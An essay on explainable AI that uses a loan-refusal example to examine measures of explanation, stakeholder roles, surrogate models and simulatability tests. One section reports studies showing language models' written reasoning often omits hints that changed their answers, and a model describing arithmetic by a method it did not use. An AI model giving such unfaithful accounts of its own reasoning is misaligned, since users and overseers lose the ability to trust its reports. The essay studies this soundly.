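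I(*e*; *ŷ* | *u*) = H(*ŷ* | *u*) − H(*ŷ* | *e*, *u*)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The formula subtracts the user's uncertainty about the prediction after the explanation from their uncertainty before it. For a yes-or-no decision that the user can predict correctly with probability *p*, the entropy is −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*).

Suppose a newcomer to lending can only guess whether the lender will approve a given applicant. The newcomer is right 50% of the time, so their uncertainty is 1 bit. After an explanation, the newcomer gets 90% of such cases right, which leaves about 0.47 bits of uncertainty, a gain of about 0.53 bits. An experienced broker who was already right 90% of the time and stays there gains nothing from the same explanation. The earlier *Learning to Explain* (2018) used mutual information without accounting for what each person already knows.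 It selects a fixed number of input features that carry as much information as possible about the model's output, so the broker and the newcomer would see the same features.

The 90% has to be the user's actual success rate. If researchers use the user's confidence instead, someone who has become 90% sure of the wrong answer is also counted as gaining 0.53 bits.

A more basic flaw is that the measure concerns the prediction, not the reasons for it. Telling the newcomer "the lender refused" removes all the uncertainty and so scores a full bit, almost twice as much as the explanation did. A rule that limits explanations to a few input features, for instance, would prevent this, but the measure does not include such a rule. The refused applicant, by contrast, already knows the decision and has no uncertainty about it, so no explanation of the refusal can score above zero.

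*Explainable Empirical Risk Minimization* (2020) uses a related quantity to train models. It treats a model as more explainable to a user when the user is less uncertain about the model's predictions. On this criterion alone, a model that rejected every loan application would be perfectly explainable to anyone who knew that it did, even if nobody knew why.

A better version might measure uncertainty about the contrast cases. Before the lender replies, the refused applicant may not know whether a clean record would have brought approval, or whether an income of 37.5 would have. If each is a 50–50 guess and the two are independent, the counterfactual explanation provides 2 bits of information, while repeating the refusal provides none. This measure is much closer to what the applicant wants, but it still counts only predictions.

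### Knowledge that is not an explanation

The working definition has the same weakness and seems too broad. Someone who reads a decision off a screen has extracted knowledge from the system without receiving an explanation of anything the model decided. The same is true of a bank teller who discovers that the software requires dates of birth with the year first, an example adapted from *Solving the Black Box Problem*.

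A rival could copy the lender's model by submitting thousands of invented applications and training a neural network on the replies. Approvals begin at an income of 25 for applicants with no missed payments, 37.5 for those with one, and 50 for those with two. The copy might predict the lender's decisions almost perfectly while the rival had no idea why the lender made any of them.

But a person who looked at the three thresholds could also learn that each missed payment raises the required income by 12.5, which is enough to answer many questions about why one applicant succeeded and another did not. They still couldn't work out the formula, because a lender that used 0.08 × income − 1.0 × missed payments, with a cut-off of 2.0, would make exactly the same decisions.

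The obvious fix is to require knowledge of why the system behaves as it does. This excludes the bare decision, the date format and the unexamined copy. Requiring novelty would exclude fewer cases. *EIS II*, a blog post on interpretability, considers but sets aside a definition that requires something novel about a system to become easier to predict or describe. The rival's copy would meet this definition, since it predicts decisions the lender has not yet made.

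However, this repair looks circular if knowing why something happened just means having an explanation of it, because an explanation would then be an exchange in which someone gets an explanation. To avoid this, "knowledge of why" needs an independent definition. A reasonable one is knowing a true fact on which the behaviour depended, relative to a contrast case. For the applicant who asks about the neighbour with the same income, this fact is the missed payment.

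On this reading, a rival gets an explanation by comparing the lender's replies to two queries that differ in one input, but not by merely storing the replies. An auditor who changes one detail at a time and watches the decision is asking why-questions of the model without using words, so it seems right to count the result as an explanation.

The repaired definition also excludes some valuable information. Calderon and Reichart mention a regulator who only needs to check that a model performs about equally well for two groups, which doesn't require learning the cause of any decision. They chose a broad definition of interpretability methods partly to include such analyses. Under the repaired definition, the regulator has learned something important about the system without receiving an explanation of it, which seems acceptable. Most of the questions people expect an explanation to answer still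 fit the definition. *GFGE* (2026) lists requests for a reason, a contrast, a hypothetical outcome, a feasible change or a global pattern. "What would I have to change?" qualifies because a correct answer identifies something on which the refusal depended. It is less clear whether a request for a global pattern qualifies, because someone can know the pattern without knowing why it holds.

### Explanations without an exchange

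The definition also seems too narrow in some cases. A lender might publish a leaflet that sets out the formula with worked examples. Most people would call this an explanation, although a leaflet can't respond to questions. *GFGE* notes that explanation is commonly understood as both a process and a product, and the leaflet is clearly a product. *What is Interpretability?* relies on this sense when it describes interpretation as turning one explanation into another that is more understandable, which means the original must be an explanation before it is easy to understand.

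Reading a leaflet can count as a minimal exchange, because the reader brings a question and finds an answer in the text. But the writer has to guess in advance which contrast the reader will ask about, so a leaflet often doesn't help someone whom a short conversation would have helped. If an explanation is an exchange, an unread leaflet is only material for one. This departs slightly from ordinary usage, but it fits the distinction between a method's output and the communication of that output.

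The definition also has difficulty with recipients who already know what they are being told. If the lender explains the refusal to a broker who had already worked it out, many people would say that the lender explained it and the broker learned nothing. But the definition implies that no explanation took place. It could be weakened to require only that the stakeholder *could* extract knowledge, but then the printout of a large network might qualify again. It seems better to accept that "explain" can refer to an attempt or to a success, and to define the success.

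Fewer recipients already know the explanation than it might seem. A broker who goes from 90% to 99% reliability gains about 0.39 bits of information, so confirmation can be worth having. An applicant who only guessed that the missed payment was responsible did not know it, however confident the guess. The lender's reply can turn that guess into knowledge, even though the applicant's belief stays the same.

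### Conversations with an explanation method

Software can support a fuller exchange than a leaflet can. *A general framework for scientifically inspired explanations in AI* (2020) proposes a simple pattern in which the user sees the output and then asks one of two kinds of question. If the user asks about a value, such as the score of 0.7, the system answers with the things that value is related to, here the income and the missed payment. If the user asks about one of these relations, the system answers with a model that accounts for it. The user can then ask about anything that has come up so far. This resembles the applicant's conversation with the adviser, except that the user has to direct the whole conversation.

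In *X-SYS*, Labarta, Hoang and colleagues (2026) treat an explanation as interactive when the user's actions can change which model or explanation the user sees, compares or tests. A screen on which the applicant can alter the income and watch the decision meets this criterion, while a fixed saliency map doesn't. The researchers also note that a system should respond within about a second to avoid interrupting the user's train of thought, but some explanation methods require orders of magnitude more computation than others. A developer may therefore have to choose between a more thorough explanation and one fast enough that people will continue the exchange.

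Other researchers have added a conversational layer to existing methods. In TalkToModel, which Slack, Krishna and colleagues presented in 2023, the user types an ordinary question about a prediction. A language model translates the question into a formal command, and the software runs the appropriate explanation method and returns the result in words. In their evaluation, 73% of healthcare workers agreed that they would use it over a point-and-click alternative. This is encouraging but does not show that they learned more. An important advantage of this design is that the content of the answer comes from calculations on the model the user asked about, while the language model handles the wording. If the translation is correct, the answer is exactly as faithful as the underlying method.

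### A language model's account of its own reasoning

A user can also ask a language model directly why it gave an answer. The model can respond to follow-up questions and reword its explanation as often as the user needs, but the explanation is another output of the same network. The user learns why the model gave the answer only if the explanation depends on what actually produced that answer.

Researchers can test this by supplying one of the causes themselves. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues studied models that write out their reasoning before answering. They gave each model multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain option. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its written reasoning acknowledged the hint. On average, Anthropic's Claude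 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%.

This is a good test of explanation because the two runs differ mainly in the hint, so an account of why the model chose C rather than its earlier answer should mention it. Most of the written accounts did not. They probably didn't omit it for brevity, since the accounts without the hint tended to be longer. The model may still have used the written steps to reach its answer, with the hint influencing which steps it wrote. Both models are well over a year old, so the percentages may not hold for current ones.

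*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) compares a model's account of its method with its internal mechanism more directly. The paper traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway in the network estimated the rough size of the sum, while another computed the last digit, since a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 must end in 5, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the method children learn at school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, and add the tens.

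The school method correctly explains why 36 + 59 is 95, but not how the network arrived at 95. The network presumably learned to describe addition from text in which people describe it, and separately learned to add. The answer would help someone who wanted help with arithmetic, but could mislead someone who wanted to predict where the network would make mistakes. The tracing could also be wrong, because the researchers worked partly with a simplified replacement for the network, though they checked their findings by intervening on the original.

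Such accounts may sometimes depend on a model's internal state. In a later experiment, reported in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Lindsey inserted the pattern of activity for a particular concept into a model and asked whether it noticed anything unusual. Claude Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the concept in about 20% of trials under the best conditions. This is unreliable, but imitation of human text can't easily explain the correct answers, because nothing in the prompt revealed which concept Lindsey had inserted. The user of an ordinary chatbot can't run this kind of test, so when the chatbot gives a reason for an answer, the user can't tell from the conversation alone whether the reason came from the process that produced the answer or from what people usually say in such cases.

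## Who the stakeholders are and what each needs to know

The value of an explanation depends partly on who receives it. Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of how it adds numbers, for example, could help one person and mislead another. Researchers have proposed several ways to classify recipients.

The working definition of a stakeholder includes people who are only affected by a system's decisions, as does the one in *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2020). *Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2023) defines a stakeholder more narrowly, as someone who directly supports the development of AI or has a vested interest in its success. The refused applicant meets neither condition, and may well want the lender to scrap the system. The wider definition seems better, because the applicant is an obvious person to want an explanation.

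### Six roles and four communities

Tomsett and colleagues divide stakeholders by their relation to the system, and a loan application is one of their examples. They distinguish six roles:

- Creators build or own the system. Here they are the lender or a software company it hired, and they want to improve the system's performance.
- Operators give the system its inputs and receive its outputs. These are the lender's customer-facing staff, who need to enter the right data and pass on useful information.
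- Executors make the decisions that the system informs. In the loan case these are senior employees, because they set the rules and the staff at the counter only communicate the result.
- Decision-subjects are the people the decisions are about. The applicant may want to know the reason out of curiosity, or in order to challenge or change the decision.
- Data-subjects are the people whose records trained the model, such as past borrowers. They may want to know how their data affects decisions about others.
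- Examiners audit or investigate the system. The financial regulator and the ombudsman fit this description.

Discussions of explanation often overlook data-subjects, who never see an output and may not know that the lender used their records. Suppose a defaulter whose record helped set the penalty for missed payments asks the lender to delete it. The penalty stays at 0.5 until the lender retrains the model, so the deletion doesn't immediately change anyone's score. In a system that compares each applicant with stored cases, the deletion could change decisions the same day. The defaulter would need to know which kind of system the lender uses.

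Examiners also need to know how the model worked when it made a decision, because they often investigate decisions from months ago. If the lender has retrained its model since then and the penalty has fallen to 0.2, the refused applicant now scores 1.2 − 0.2 = 1.0, and an ombudsman who reran the application would see an approval. Tomsett and colleagues therefore want the system either to store its explanations or to be able to reproduce them exactly, which they admit could take a great deal of resources for models that update continuously.

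The same five researchers proposed a second division in *Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (Preece, Harborne and colleagues, 2018), based on what people mean when they ask an AI system "why?". Developers ask so they can test and debug an application. Theorists want to understand the fundamental properties of neural networks. Ethicists, a group that includes lawyers, journalists and politicians as well as computer scientists, want assurance that a system is fair and that someone is accountable for it. Users want help deciding whether to act on an output or justifying what they did.

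Preece and colleagues connect these motives to the distinction in software engineering between verification, which checks that engineers built the system correctly, and validation, which checks that they built the right system. They suggest, "at risk of over-generalising", that developers and theorists care more about verification and so prefer explanations drawn from a model's inner workings, while users and ethicists care more about validation and get more from post-hoc explanations such as similar past cases. The loan formula could pass verification because the software computes 0.7 correctly, but fail validation because the training data left out everyone who recently moved to the country.

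Their user community is very broad. In their insurance company example, it includes the employee who operates the tool, the director and the clients. They add in a footnote that people affected by a decision may belong with the users or with the ethicists, depending on how much power they think they have over the outcome. So an applicant whose sense of that power changes during a complaint could move from one community to the other, even though their relation to the lender is the same.

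### From an explanation to what the stakeholder wanted

*What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?* (Langer, Oster and colleagues, 2021) starts with people's interests, needs and demands regarding a system, which it calls desiderata, and works back to the explanation. It collects nearly 30 desiderata, including fairness, usability, legal compliance and trust, from more than 100 publications. It assigns each to one or more of five classes of stakeholder: users, developers, affected parties, regulators, and deployers, who decide where to use a system. In this scheme, a loan officer is a user and a loan applicant is an affected party.

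The list is a useful inventory but weak evidence of what people want. Langer and colleagues report that most of the publications only claim that explanations help satisfy a desideratum. When a publication named no stakeholder, Langer and colleagues assigned one themselves, mostly by common sense.

Their more important contribution is a model of how an explanation is supposed to help. It has four steps:

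1. An explainability approach extracts information from the system and presents it to someone.
2. This produces explanatory information, which can differ in kind (causal or counterfactual, for example), format, accuracy, completeness and complexity.
3. The stakeholder engages with the information and gains some understanding of the system.
4. The understanding affects how far the system satisfies the stakeholder's desiderata.

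Context influences the last two steps. The same information may produce less understanding under time pressure. A person may also need more understanding when the stakes are high, and is more likely to want an explanation after a bad outcome. Langer and colleagues cite a study by Kizilcec in which explanatory information affected people's judgments of a process's fairness only when the outcome violated their expectations.

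The fourth step has two parts. A desideratum is satisfied "substantially" if the system has the desired property, and "epistemically" if the stakeholder can tell whether it does. An explanation can always help the stakeholder tell, but often can't do much to give the system the property.

Suppose the refused applicant wants fair treatment. The lender searches for a counterfactual (step 1) and writes that a clean record would have led to approval (step 2). The applicant now understands that the missed payment made the difference (step 3), but still can't judge whether the refusal was fair, because the letter doesn't include how the lender treats other people or why the penalty is so large. The process failed at step 2 because the lender gave the wrong kind of information. If the lender then supplies the missing facts, the applicant may be able to see that the penalty is unfair. That would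 satisfy the epistemic part of the desideratum, but no further explanation can satisfy the substantial part, because the lender has to change the formula.

This ability to locate a failure is the model's best feature. The model also allows for explanations that work but are unwelcome. Someone who learns where a system tends to fail can better judge how far to trust it, and may trust it less. In an experiment by Langer and other colleagues, additional information about an automated hiring system made it seem more transparent but reduced people's acceptance of it. That result might please a regulator but not the company that deployed the system.

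However, the claim that explanations satisfy every desideratum through understanding seems too strong. A deployer who wants customers to accept decisions might succeed with the invented letter about changes of address, which gives them no understanding of the system. Langer and colleagues do say that some desiderata may turn out to be morally or legally unjustifiable, and this one would be a good candidate. But then their model describes how explanations ought to satisfy people, and researchers who measure only satisfaction could easily miss cases where an explanation satisfies people in some other way.

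### Why a role does not settle what someone needs

*Beyond Expertise and Roles* (Suresh, Gomez et al., 2021) objects that classifications like these conflate what a person does, what they know and what they want. For example, one scheme's category of model "consumers" could include both a doctor and a patient, who need quite different explanations of the same diagnosis. An auditor without an engineer's training might want the feature-level detail that most schemes reserve for engineers. People also need different explanations as they get used to a model, even if they stay in the same job, and classifying them by role tends to hide this.

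A single scale from novice to expert doesn't account for people knowing about different things. For example, someone who has lived with a medical condition for years knows things about it that a machine-learning researcher doesn't.

Suresh and colleagues instead describe what people know separately from what they need. They divide knowledge into formal knowledge, which comes from textbooks, instrumental knowledge, which is skill in using tools, and personal knowledge, which comes from experience and includes a person's values. Each kind can concern machine learning, the domain of the data (such as lending) or the "milieu", meaning the physical and social surroundings, which gives nine combinations. For example, an engineer's feel for which settings make training work is personal knowledge of machine learning. A historian who has studied redlining, the practice of denying loans to whole neighbourhoods,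 has formal knowledge of the milieu.

Needs have three levels. At the top are two long-term goals, understanding the model and trusting it. Below these are seven objectives: debugging or improving the model, complying with rules, deciding how to act on an output, justifying an action, finding out how one's data is used, learning about the domain, and contesting a decision. At the bottom are five tasks, which are concrete enough for researchers to test:

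- Assess how reliable a particular prediction is.
- Detect mistaken, discriminatory or arbitrary behaviour.
- Find out what information the model uses.
- Find out how different factors influence the output.
- Learn the model's strengths and limitations.

One task can serve several objectives. A loan applicant might check a model for discrimination in order to contest a refusal, and a loan officer might do the same to decide whether to follow the model's advice.

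To test the framework, Suresh and colleagues applied it to 58 papers that discuss the users of interpretable systems. At least two of them coded each paper, and they settled disagreements by discussion. Every category appeared in more than one paper, but some were much more common than others. Instrumental knowledge of machine learning appeared in 23 papers and formal knowledge of the milieu in only 4. Among the objectives, debugging appeared in 21 papers, justifying actions also in 21, contesting a decision in 7 and finding out how one's data is used in 6. The papers on these last two objectives mostly made legal arguments for them rather than developing methods for achieving them.

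This is reasonable evidence that the vocabulary covers the literature, but it isn't very independent, since the people who devised the categories also did the coding, and the sample included papers they had used to devise them. It also can't show that the framework predicts what real people need better than roles do, because the test involved papers and no stakeholders. One need found in the papers, persuading the user, didn't fit the framework. Suresh and colleagues left it out on the grounds that companies impose it on stakeholders, who don't have it themselves.

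### Both approaches applied to one refusal

The table below shows what the two approaches seem to recommend for the loan example. Its middle column draws on Tomsett's roles and on Langer's suggestion that, for questions of fairness, affected parties will tend to need explanations of single decisions and regulators will tend to need explanations of the whole model.

| Person | What the role suggests | What a specific objective may require |
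|---|---|---|
| Refused applicant | A counterfactual: an income of 37.5, or no missed payments | To contest the refusal: whether the record is right, and whether the rule is discriminatory or arbitrary |
| Loan officer | An attribution: −0.4 for income, −0.5 for the missed payment | To decide on an exception: how often people who score about 0.7 repay |
| Bank's engineer | The formula, the training data and the errors on past cases | To comply with the law: how the formula's effects differ between protected groups |
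| Regulator | The general pattern: each missed payment raises the required income by 12.5 | To settle one complaint: this applicant's refusal, under the model in use that day |

The difference matters most for the applicant. Suresh and colleagues imagine someone in a redlined neighbourhood who wants to contest a mortgage refusal and is told that they would have been approved with $3,000 more income. The statement may be true, but it presents the decision as settled and leaves it to the applicant to change. Evidence that the model discriminates or decides arbitrarily would be much more useful to them. An applicant who accepts the rule and plans to apply again next year would probably prefer the income figure.

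Tomsett and colleagues mention that decision-subjects may want to challenge a decision or change it. Knowing that a loan applicant is a decision-subject gives the lender this shortlist of needs, but the lender still has to find out which of them the applicant has.

An attribution shows a loan officer what lowered a customer's score, and the officer can repeat this to the customer. It doesn't show whether the score is a good guide to repayment. An officer who is considering an exception needs to know how reliable the prediction is, and a new employee may need this more than a colleague who has seen how hundreds of similar loans turned out.

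The engineer's needs differ least between the columns, since most of what they might want to know can be calculated from the formula and the data. But the engineer may not be the person best placed to find a fault, although most schemes list debugging as a need of engineers only. Suppose the "missed" payment arrived on time, and the lender's software recorded it late because of a bank holiday. The applicant knows when they paid, so an explanation that mentions the missed payment gives them the chance to report the error.

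A lender usually knows someone's role before the conversation begins but has to ask about their objective. Roles therefore seem a sensible basis for the first explanation, provided that the lender also asks what the person hopes to do with it.

### Who received explanations in practice

Bhatt and colleagues conducted two sets of interviews. The first consisted of about 20 interviews with data scientists in technology and finance whose teams did not use explanation tools. The second involved about 30 people at roughly 20 organisations, most of them members of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that develops good practice for the industry. About a third of this second group were executives and about half were research scientists or engineers. These interviews are separate from the workshop on external stakeholders that Bhatt also reported in 2020.

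In the second group, machine-learning engineers and research scientists were the most common recipients of explanations, followed by domain experts such as loan officers and content moderators. The study details eight selected uses. Engineers received the explanations in five of them, and loan officers, risk analysts and content moderators in one each. None was for the people the model made decisions about. Interviewees reported deploying only methods that explain individual predictions, not methods that explain a model as a whole.

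One organisation worked with lenders on credit risk. Before a model went into use, risk analysts used Shapley values to check that it relied on the same features as a human would. Loan officers could also see the values, and customer-support staff could use them to tell people what had gone into a decision. The organisation hoped to show the values directly to borrowers but had not yet done so.

The interviewees gave several reasons for keeping explanations in-house. Explanations often disagreed with the judgement of domain experts, sometimes because the model had picked up an accidental correlation. An engineer could treat the disagreement as a clue, but a customer might find it baffling. Some methods risked revealing private data, and others were too slow. One insurer wanted to show drivers which past drivers had most influenced their premiums, but the calculation took too long, and when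 it did finish, it tended to pick out the same few very unusual drivers for everybody.

Bhatt and colleagues also concluded that organisations had no framework for deciding why they wanted an explanation. Their own categories show that roles can be hard to separate. They define an end user as someone who consumes a model's output or makes a decision based on it. That definition fits a loan officer, yet they count loan officers as domain experts and mostly use "end users" for people outside the organisation.

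These findings are dated, because the interviews took place before 2020, when few people could type a question to a model and get an answer in ordinary language. The sample was also small and skewed towards organisations already interested in responsible AI. Feature attribution, the most common technique in the interviews, was still widely used by the practitioners Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed for their 2026 paper, but that doesn't show who reads the results today.

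### What role-holders said they wanted

Hoffman and colleagues interviewed 18 professionals who had developed or used AI or autonomous systems about their own need for explanations. The interviews averaged 23 minutes. Only about half said that they always wanted explanations, or that they needed better ones than they had received.

This result is surprising because the field tends to assume a large unmet demand for explanations, but it is easy to read too much into the answers of nine out of 18 people. Someone who doesn't always want an explanation may want one badly when something goes wrong. The participants were all mid-career or senior, with postgraduate degrees, and many could presumably find things out in other ways. A main finding was that they needed access to people, such as engineers and vendors they trusted, to understand a system to their satisfaction. They wanted to know how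 a system fails and misleads as much as how it works, and some needed to understand it well enough to explain it to someone else.

The interviews support the objection to grouping stakeholders by role. All but two participants had experience in more than one role, and Hoffman and colleagues conclude that the kind of explanation people need depends only to a limited extent on their stakeholder group. People in the same group had different responsibilities, which often changed, so they needed to make sense of different things.

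Both interview studies recruited professionals, so their findings about needs may not apply to someone like the refused applicant, who can't phone the vendor and usually hasn't chosen to deal with the system.

### One explanation for several audiences

Preece and colleagues suggest a single explanation in layers, from which each recipient unpacks what they need, so a lender might not have to write a separate one for each person. The first layer, traceability, ties the explanation to the model's internal states. The second, justification, relates the input to the output in meaningful terms. The third, assurance, gives grounds for confidence that the system generally does the right thing. In their example, a wildlife monitor labels a picture "gorilla", and the three layers are a saliency map, notes identifying the highlighted regions as features of a gorilla, and examples showing that the system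 doesn't give this label to pictures of humans.

For the refused applicant, the first layer would be the formula with its inputs, and the second might be the comparison with a neighbour who had the same income and no missed payments. The third would have to include evidence about other applicants, such as error rates for different groups, because a single refusal cannot show that the lender's decisions are sound in general. The layers of the composite explanation therefore differ in content as well as wording.

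IBM has built something similar for lending, the AI Explainability 360 demonstration. According to Hoffman and colleagues, it has separate interfaces for a bank customer, a loan officer and a data scientist, ranging from individual cases to large-scale views of the data. This shows that developers can build such a system, but not that the three audiences learn what they need from it. Sorting people by role also brings back the earlier problem, because a customer who wants to contest a refusal may need the data scientist's view, perhaps with help from an adviser who can read it. Langer and colleagues allow for such a go-between, who has to understand the system before explaining it to someone else.

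A lender may have reasons to restrict some layers, such as protecting the privacy of past borrowers or stopping applicants from gaming the score. But the layers that different people see should at least be consistent, which is hard because correct explanations can differ when they use different comparisons. Suppose the loan officer's screen compares the applicant with someone who earns 40 and has missed no payments, while the customer's letter uses someone who earns 50. The officer will see the missed payment as the main reason for the refusal, the applicant will see income, and both will be right. Unless each explanation includes its comparison, they may argue about which one is wrong.

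## Whether the stakeholder has learned anything

Under the working definition, an exchange is an explanation only if the stakeholder comes away knowing why the system behaved as it did. A lender can choose suitable content for each recipient without knowing whether anyone learned from it. Learning is difficult to check, partly because people use "knowledge" for several outcomes that can occur separately.

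Suppose an adviser tells the refused applicant that the missed payment made the difference between them and the neighbour with the same income. The applicant now has a true belief about the system, but may still be unable to tell whether someone with an income of 55 and two missed payments would get a loan. (That person would, with a score of 2.2 − 1.0 = 1.2.) To work that out, the applicant would need to understand the system well enough to reason about new cases. The applicant may also feel that they understand the decision, whether or not they do.

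Páez (2020), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, illustrates the difference between belief and understanding with someone who has often heard that greenhouse gases are warming the earth. This person knows why the earth is warming but can't work out what would happen if all human activity ceased, or if a huge volcano erupted. For Páez, understanding why something happened requires being able to answer such what-if questions, which requires some grasp of the larger system. Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024), in *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, also define understanding through human abilities. A practical advantage of this approach is that researchers can test an ability without relying on the person's own opinion of it.

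The working definition requires less than this, since one fact that the refusal depended on is enough. But the fact must be true, which some philosophers think is too strict.

### Whether an explanation has to be true

The dispute mostly concerns surrogates, which are simple models fitted to the outputs of a complicated one. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that explaining black boxes instead of building readable models is likely to perpetuate bad practices and could cause catastrophic harm. One of her reasons is that such explanations must be wrong somewhere. If a surrogate always agreed with the original model, a lender could use the surrogate and discard the original. A surrogate that agrees with the model on 90% of applicants mispredicts the model's decision for the other 10%, and an applicant may not know which group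 they are in. Even when the two models agree, they may have used different information.

In the loan example, a crude surrogate might be "the lender refuses anyone with a missed payment". This correctly predicts the applicant's refusal and correctly implies that a clean record would have brought approval. But it suggests that a higher income would not have helped, when an income of 37.5 would have been enough.

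Páez accepts that surrogates are not strictly true but argues that this does not disqualify them. A subway map distorts distances and the positions of tunnels, yet it improves passengers' understanding of the network as long as the lines, stations and intersections are correct. An engineer can use Newtonian physics, which is strictly false, to find out why a bridge collapsed. Páez considers a surrogate acceptable if it fits the original model well enough, comes with adequate information about its limits, and makes sense to its intended user.

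The condition about limits matters a lot. The lender could keep the crude rule and add that it holds for incomes from 25 up to 37.5. Within that range the rule makes no mistakes, because everyone with a clean record scores at least 1.0 and everyone with a missed payment scores less. The applicant would then have a true and useful statement and know that it stops applying at 37.5.

Páez also makes the stronger claim that true causal explanations of black-box decisions are unattainable, because the functions are too complex and nobody can trace a decision through the network. This seems mistaken for many of the questions people ask. If the model always gives the same output for the same input, the lender can rerun the application with a clean record and see whether the decision changes. The result shows whether the refusal depended on the record, however many parameters the model has. Páez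 objects that someone who varies the inputs can form only weakly supported generalisations. That is a good reason not to infer the model's general behaviour from a few queries, but it doesn't undermine the answer to any single query.

Fleisher's *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (2022) offers the most detailed defence of surrogates. He reconstructs the objection to them in three premises: a surrogate computes a different function from the original model; it is imperfectly faithful to that model; and anything with both features probably doesn't provide much understanding. Fleisher grants the first two premises but rejects the third, because scientific models have both features too. The ideal gas law assumes that molecules never interact. A well-known model of why vampire bats share food assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually. These false assumptions help scientists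 learn from the models by leaving out complications that would hide the pattern of interest.

Fleisher's main example from AI is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), a popular attribution method. LIME makes small changes to an input, records how the model responds, and fits a linear formula to the responses. The weights in this formula indicate which features mattered for inputs like this one. Fleisher thinks a weight of zero works like the missing interactions in the gas law, because it signals that a feature makes no important difference in the circumstances.

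The loan example shows both the attraction of this view and a problem with it. Suppose LIME explains the refusal by varying the applicant's income by at most 5 in either direction. The lender refuses every version with the missed payment and approves every version without it, so income gets a weight of zero. If LIME varies the income by up to 10, some versions reach 37.5 and income gets a positive weight. Fleisher could reasonably defend the zero, since people are more likely to manage small changes than large ones, and a rise of 5 would make no difference. But an applicant who took the zero to mean that the lender ignores income would be wrong. To avoid this mistake, they would need to know how far LIME had varied the income, and Moshkovitz and colleagues complain that researchers have not made explicit what this setting is supposed to control.

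Fleisher admits that current methods often disagree about which features mattered and that some can be manipulated. He claims only that there is no objection in principle to learning from a surrogate. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, similarly answers Rudin by pointing out that science has never demanded strict fidelity to the truth.

They seem right about this, but it doesn't refute Rudin's practical advice. Unlike a physicist, who can't replace a gas with one that is easier to understand, a lender can often replace its model with a readable one. When it can, it has to justify using an approximation at all. Even so, Moshkovitz and colleagues, including Rudin, accept in their 2026 paper that summaries of a model often trade some fidelity for usability.

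In *Scientific Theory of a Black-Box* (2026), Müller, Toborek and colleagues propose a stricter standard for surrogates. A surrogate must reproduce the original model's output on every available observation, and its keepers must revise it whenever a new observation contradicts it. They do not claim that it captures the model's hidden reasoning. Suppose again that the lender subtracts a further 0.2 when an applicant has both a missed payment and an income below 35. The original two-term formula would still predict every decision correctly, because nobody in that group reaches 1.0 even without this deduction. But it would give the refused applicant a score of 0.7 instead of 0.5. The formula therefore meets the standard if the observations include only decisions, but not if they include scores. Müller and colleagues require the builder to specify which they include.

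The working definition allows idealisation because it requires what the stakeholder comes to know to be true, but not every feature of the material. A passenger can learn from a distorted map that the next station is an interchange. If they also use the map to estimate walking distances, they may form a false belief, in which case the map has explained nothing about distances.

### Predicting the model on new inputs

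Researchers can test understanding directly by asking people to predict what a model will do. Simulatability is a measure of how well they manage this after receiving explanations. Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal used the following basic procedure in *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020):

1. Participants study some inputs together with the model's outputs.
2. They predict the model's outputs on other inputs.
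3. They study the examples again, this time with explanations.
4. They make predictions again, without any explanations of the test cases.
5. The researchers compare the two sets of predictions.

If newcomers to lending predicted 12 of 20 decisions correctly at step 2 and 16 at step 4, their accuracy would have improved by 20 percentage points. Some researchers give the explanations to one group and withhold them from another, which also controls for practice.

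The test cases have to be new because participants could remember outputs they had already seen. Explanations of the test cases can also give the output away. For example, a participant who reads a letter citing a missed payment could guess that the loan was denied without understanding the loan formula. The researchers also have to include enough cases in which the model is wrong. Otherwise someone who is good at judging borrowers could appear to understand the model just by giving the correct answer to each case.

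Hase and Bansal tested five types of explanation, including LIME, on film reviews and on a table of personal data used to predict income. In a second version of the test, participants saw one case and predicted how the model would respond to an altered version of it. The explanations clearly improved people's predictions in very few conditions. LIME helped on the tabular data, and explanations based on similar past cases helped with altered inputs. The mostly disappointing results of this careful experiment suggest that researchers shouldn't assume a method works just because its output looks informative.

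Simpler models are easier to predict. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) reports preregistered experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices in New York with help from a model. The model used either two or eight features, and participants either saw its formula or did not. Those who saw a formula with two features were better at predicting the model's estimates. The format of a model can also matter. Páez cites a 2011 study by Huysmans and colleagues in which 51 business students solved credit-scoring problems more accurately and quickly with decision tables than with trees or lists of rules, though the models were extremely simple.

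Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so in *Evaluating Explanations* (2020), Danish Pruthi and colleagues replaced the participant with a second model. They trained a "student" model to imitate a "teacher" model, with and without explanations of the teacher's outputs. They scored each explanation method by how much it improved the student's accuracy on new cases, for which the student received no explanations. This makes it practical to compare many methods, and the rankings were fairly consistent across different kinds of student. But a student model might benefit from a pattern in the explanations that no person would notice, so the results are at best indirect evidence about human understanding.

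In later experiments, no explanation method has clearly outperformed the others. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2022) tested image attribution methods on 1,150 people and found that the methods' usefulness varied widely across three tasks. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) adapted the test to language models. If a model answers that eagles can fly "because all birds can fly", a reader will expect it to give the same answer about penguins. The study checked whether models met such expectations and found that GPT-4 and others often did not. Explanations that seemed more plausible did not do better on the test. GPT-4 is several generations old, so current models may not share its failures, but the method applies to any system that explains itself in words.

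Simulatability is probably the best general measure available, but it suits an engineer or a regulator, who needs to know the model's general behaviour, better than someone with a question about one decision. An applicant who learns that the missed payment made the difference may have exactly the knowledge they wanted and still do poorly on a test about twenty strangers. A high score also doesn't show that someone has received an explanation, since the rival who copied the lender's model would do very well without one.

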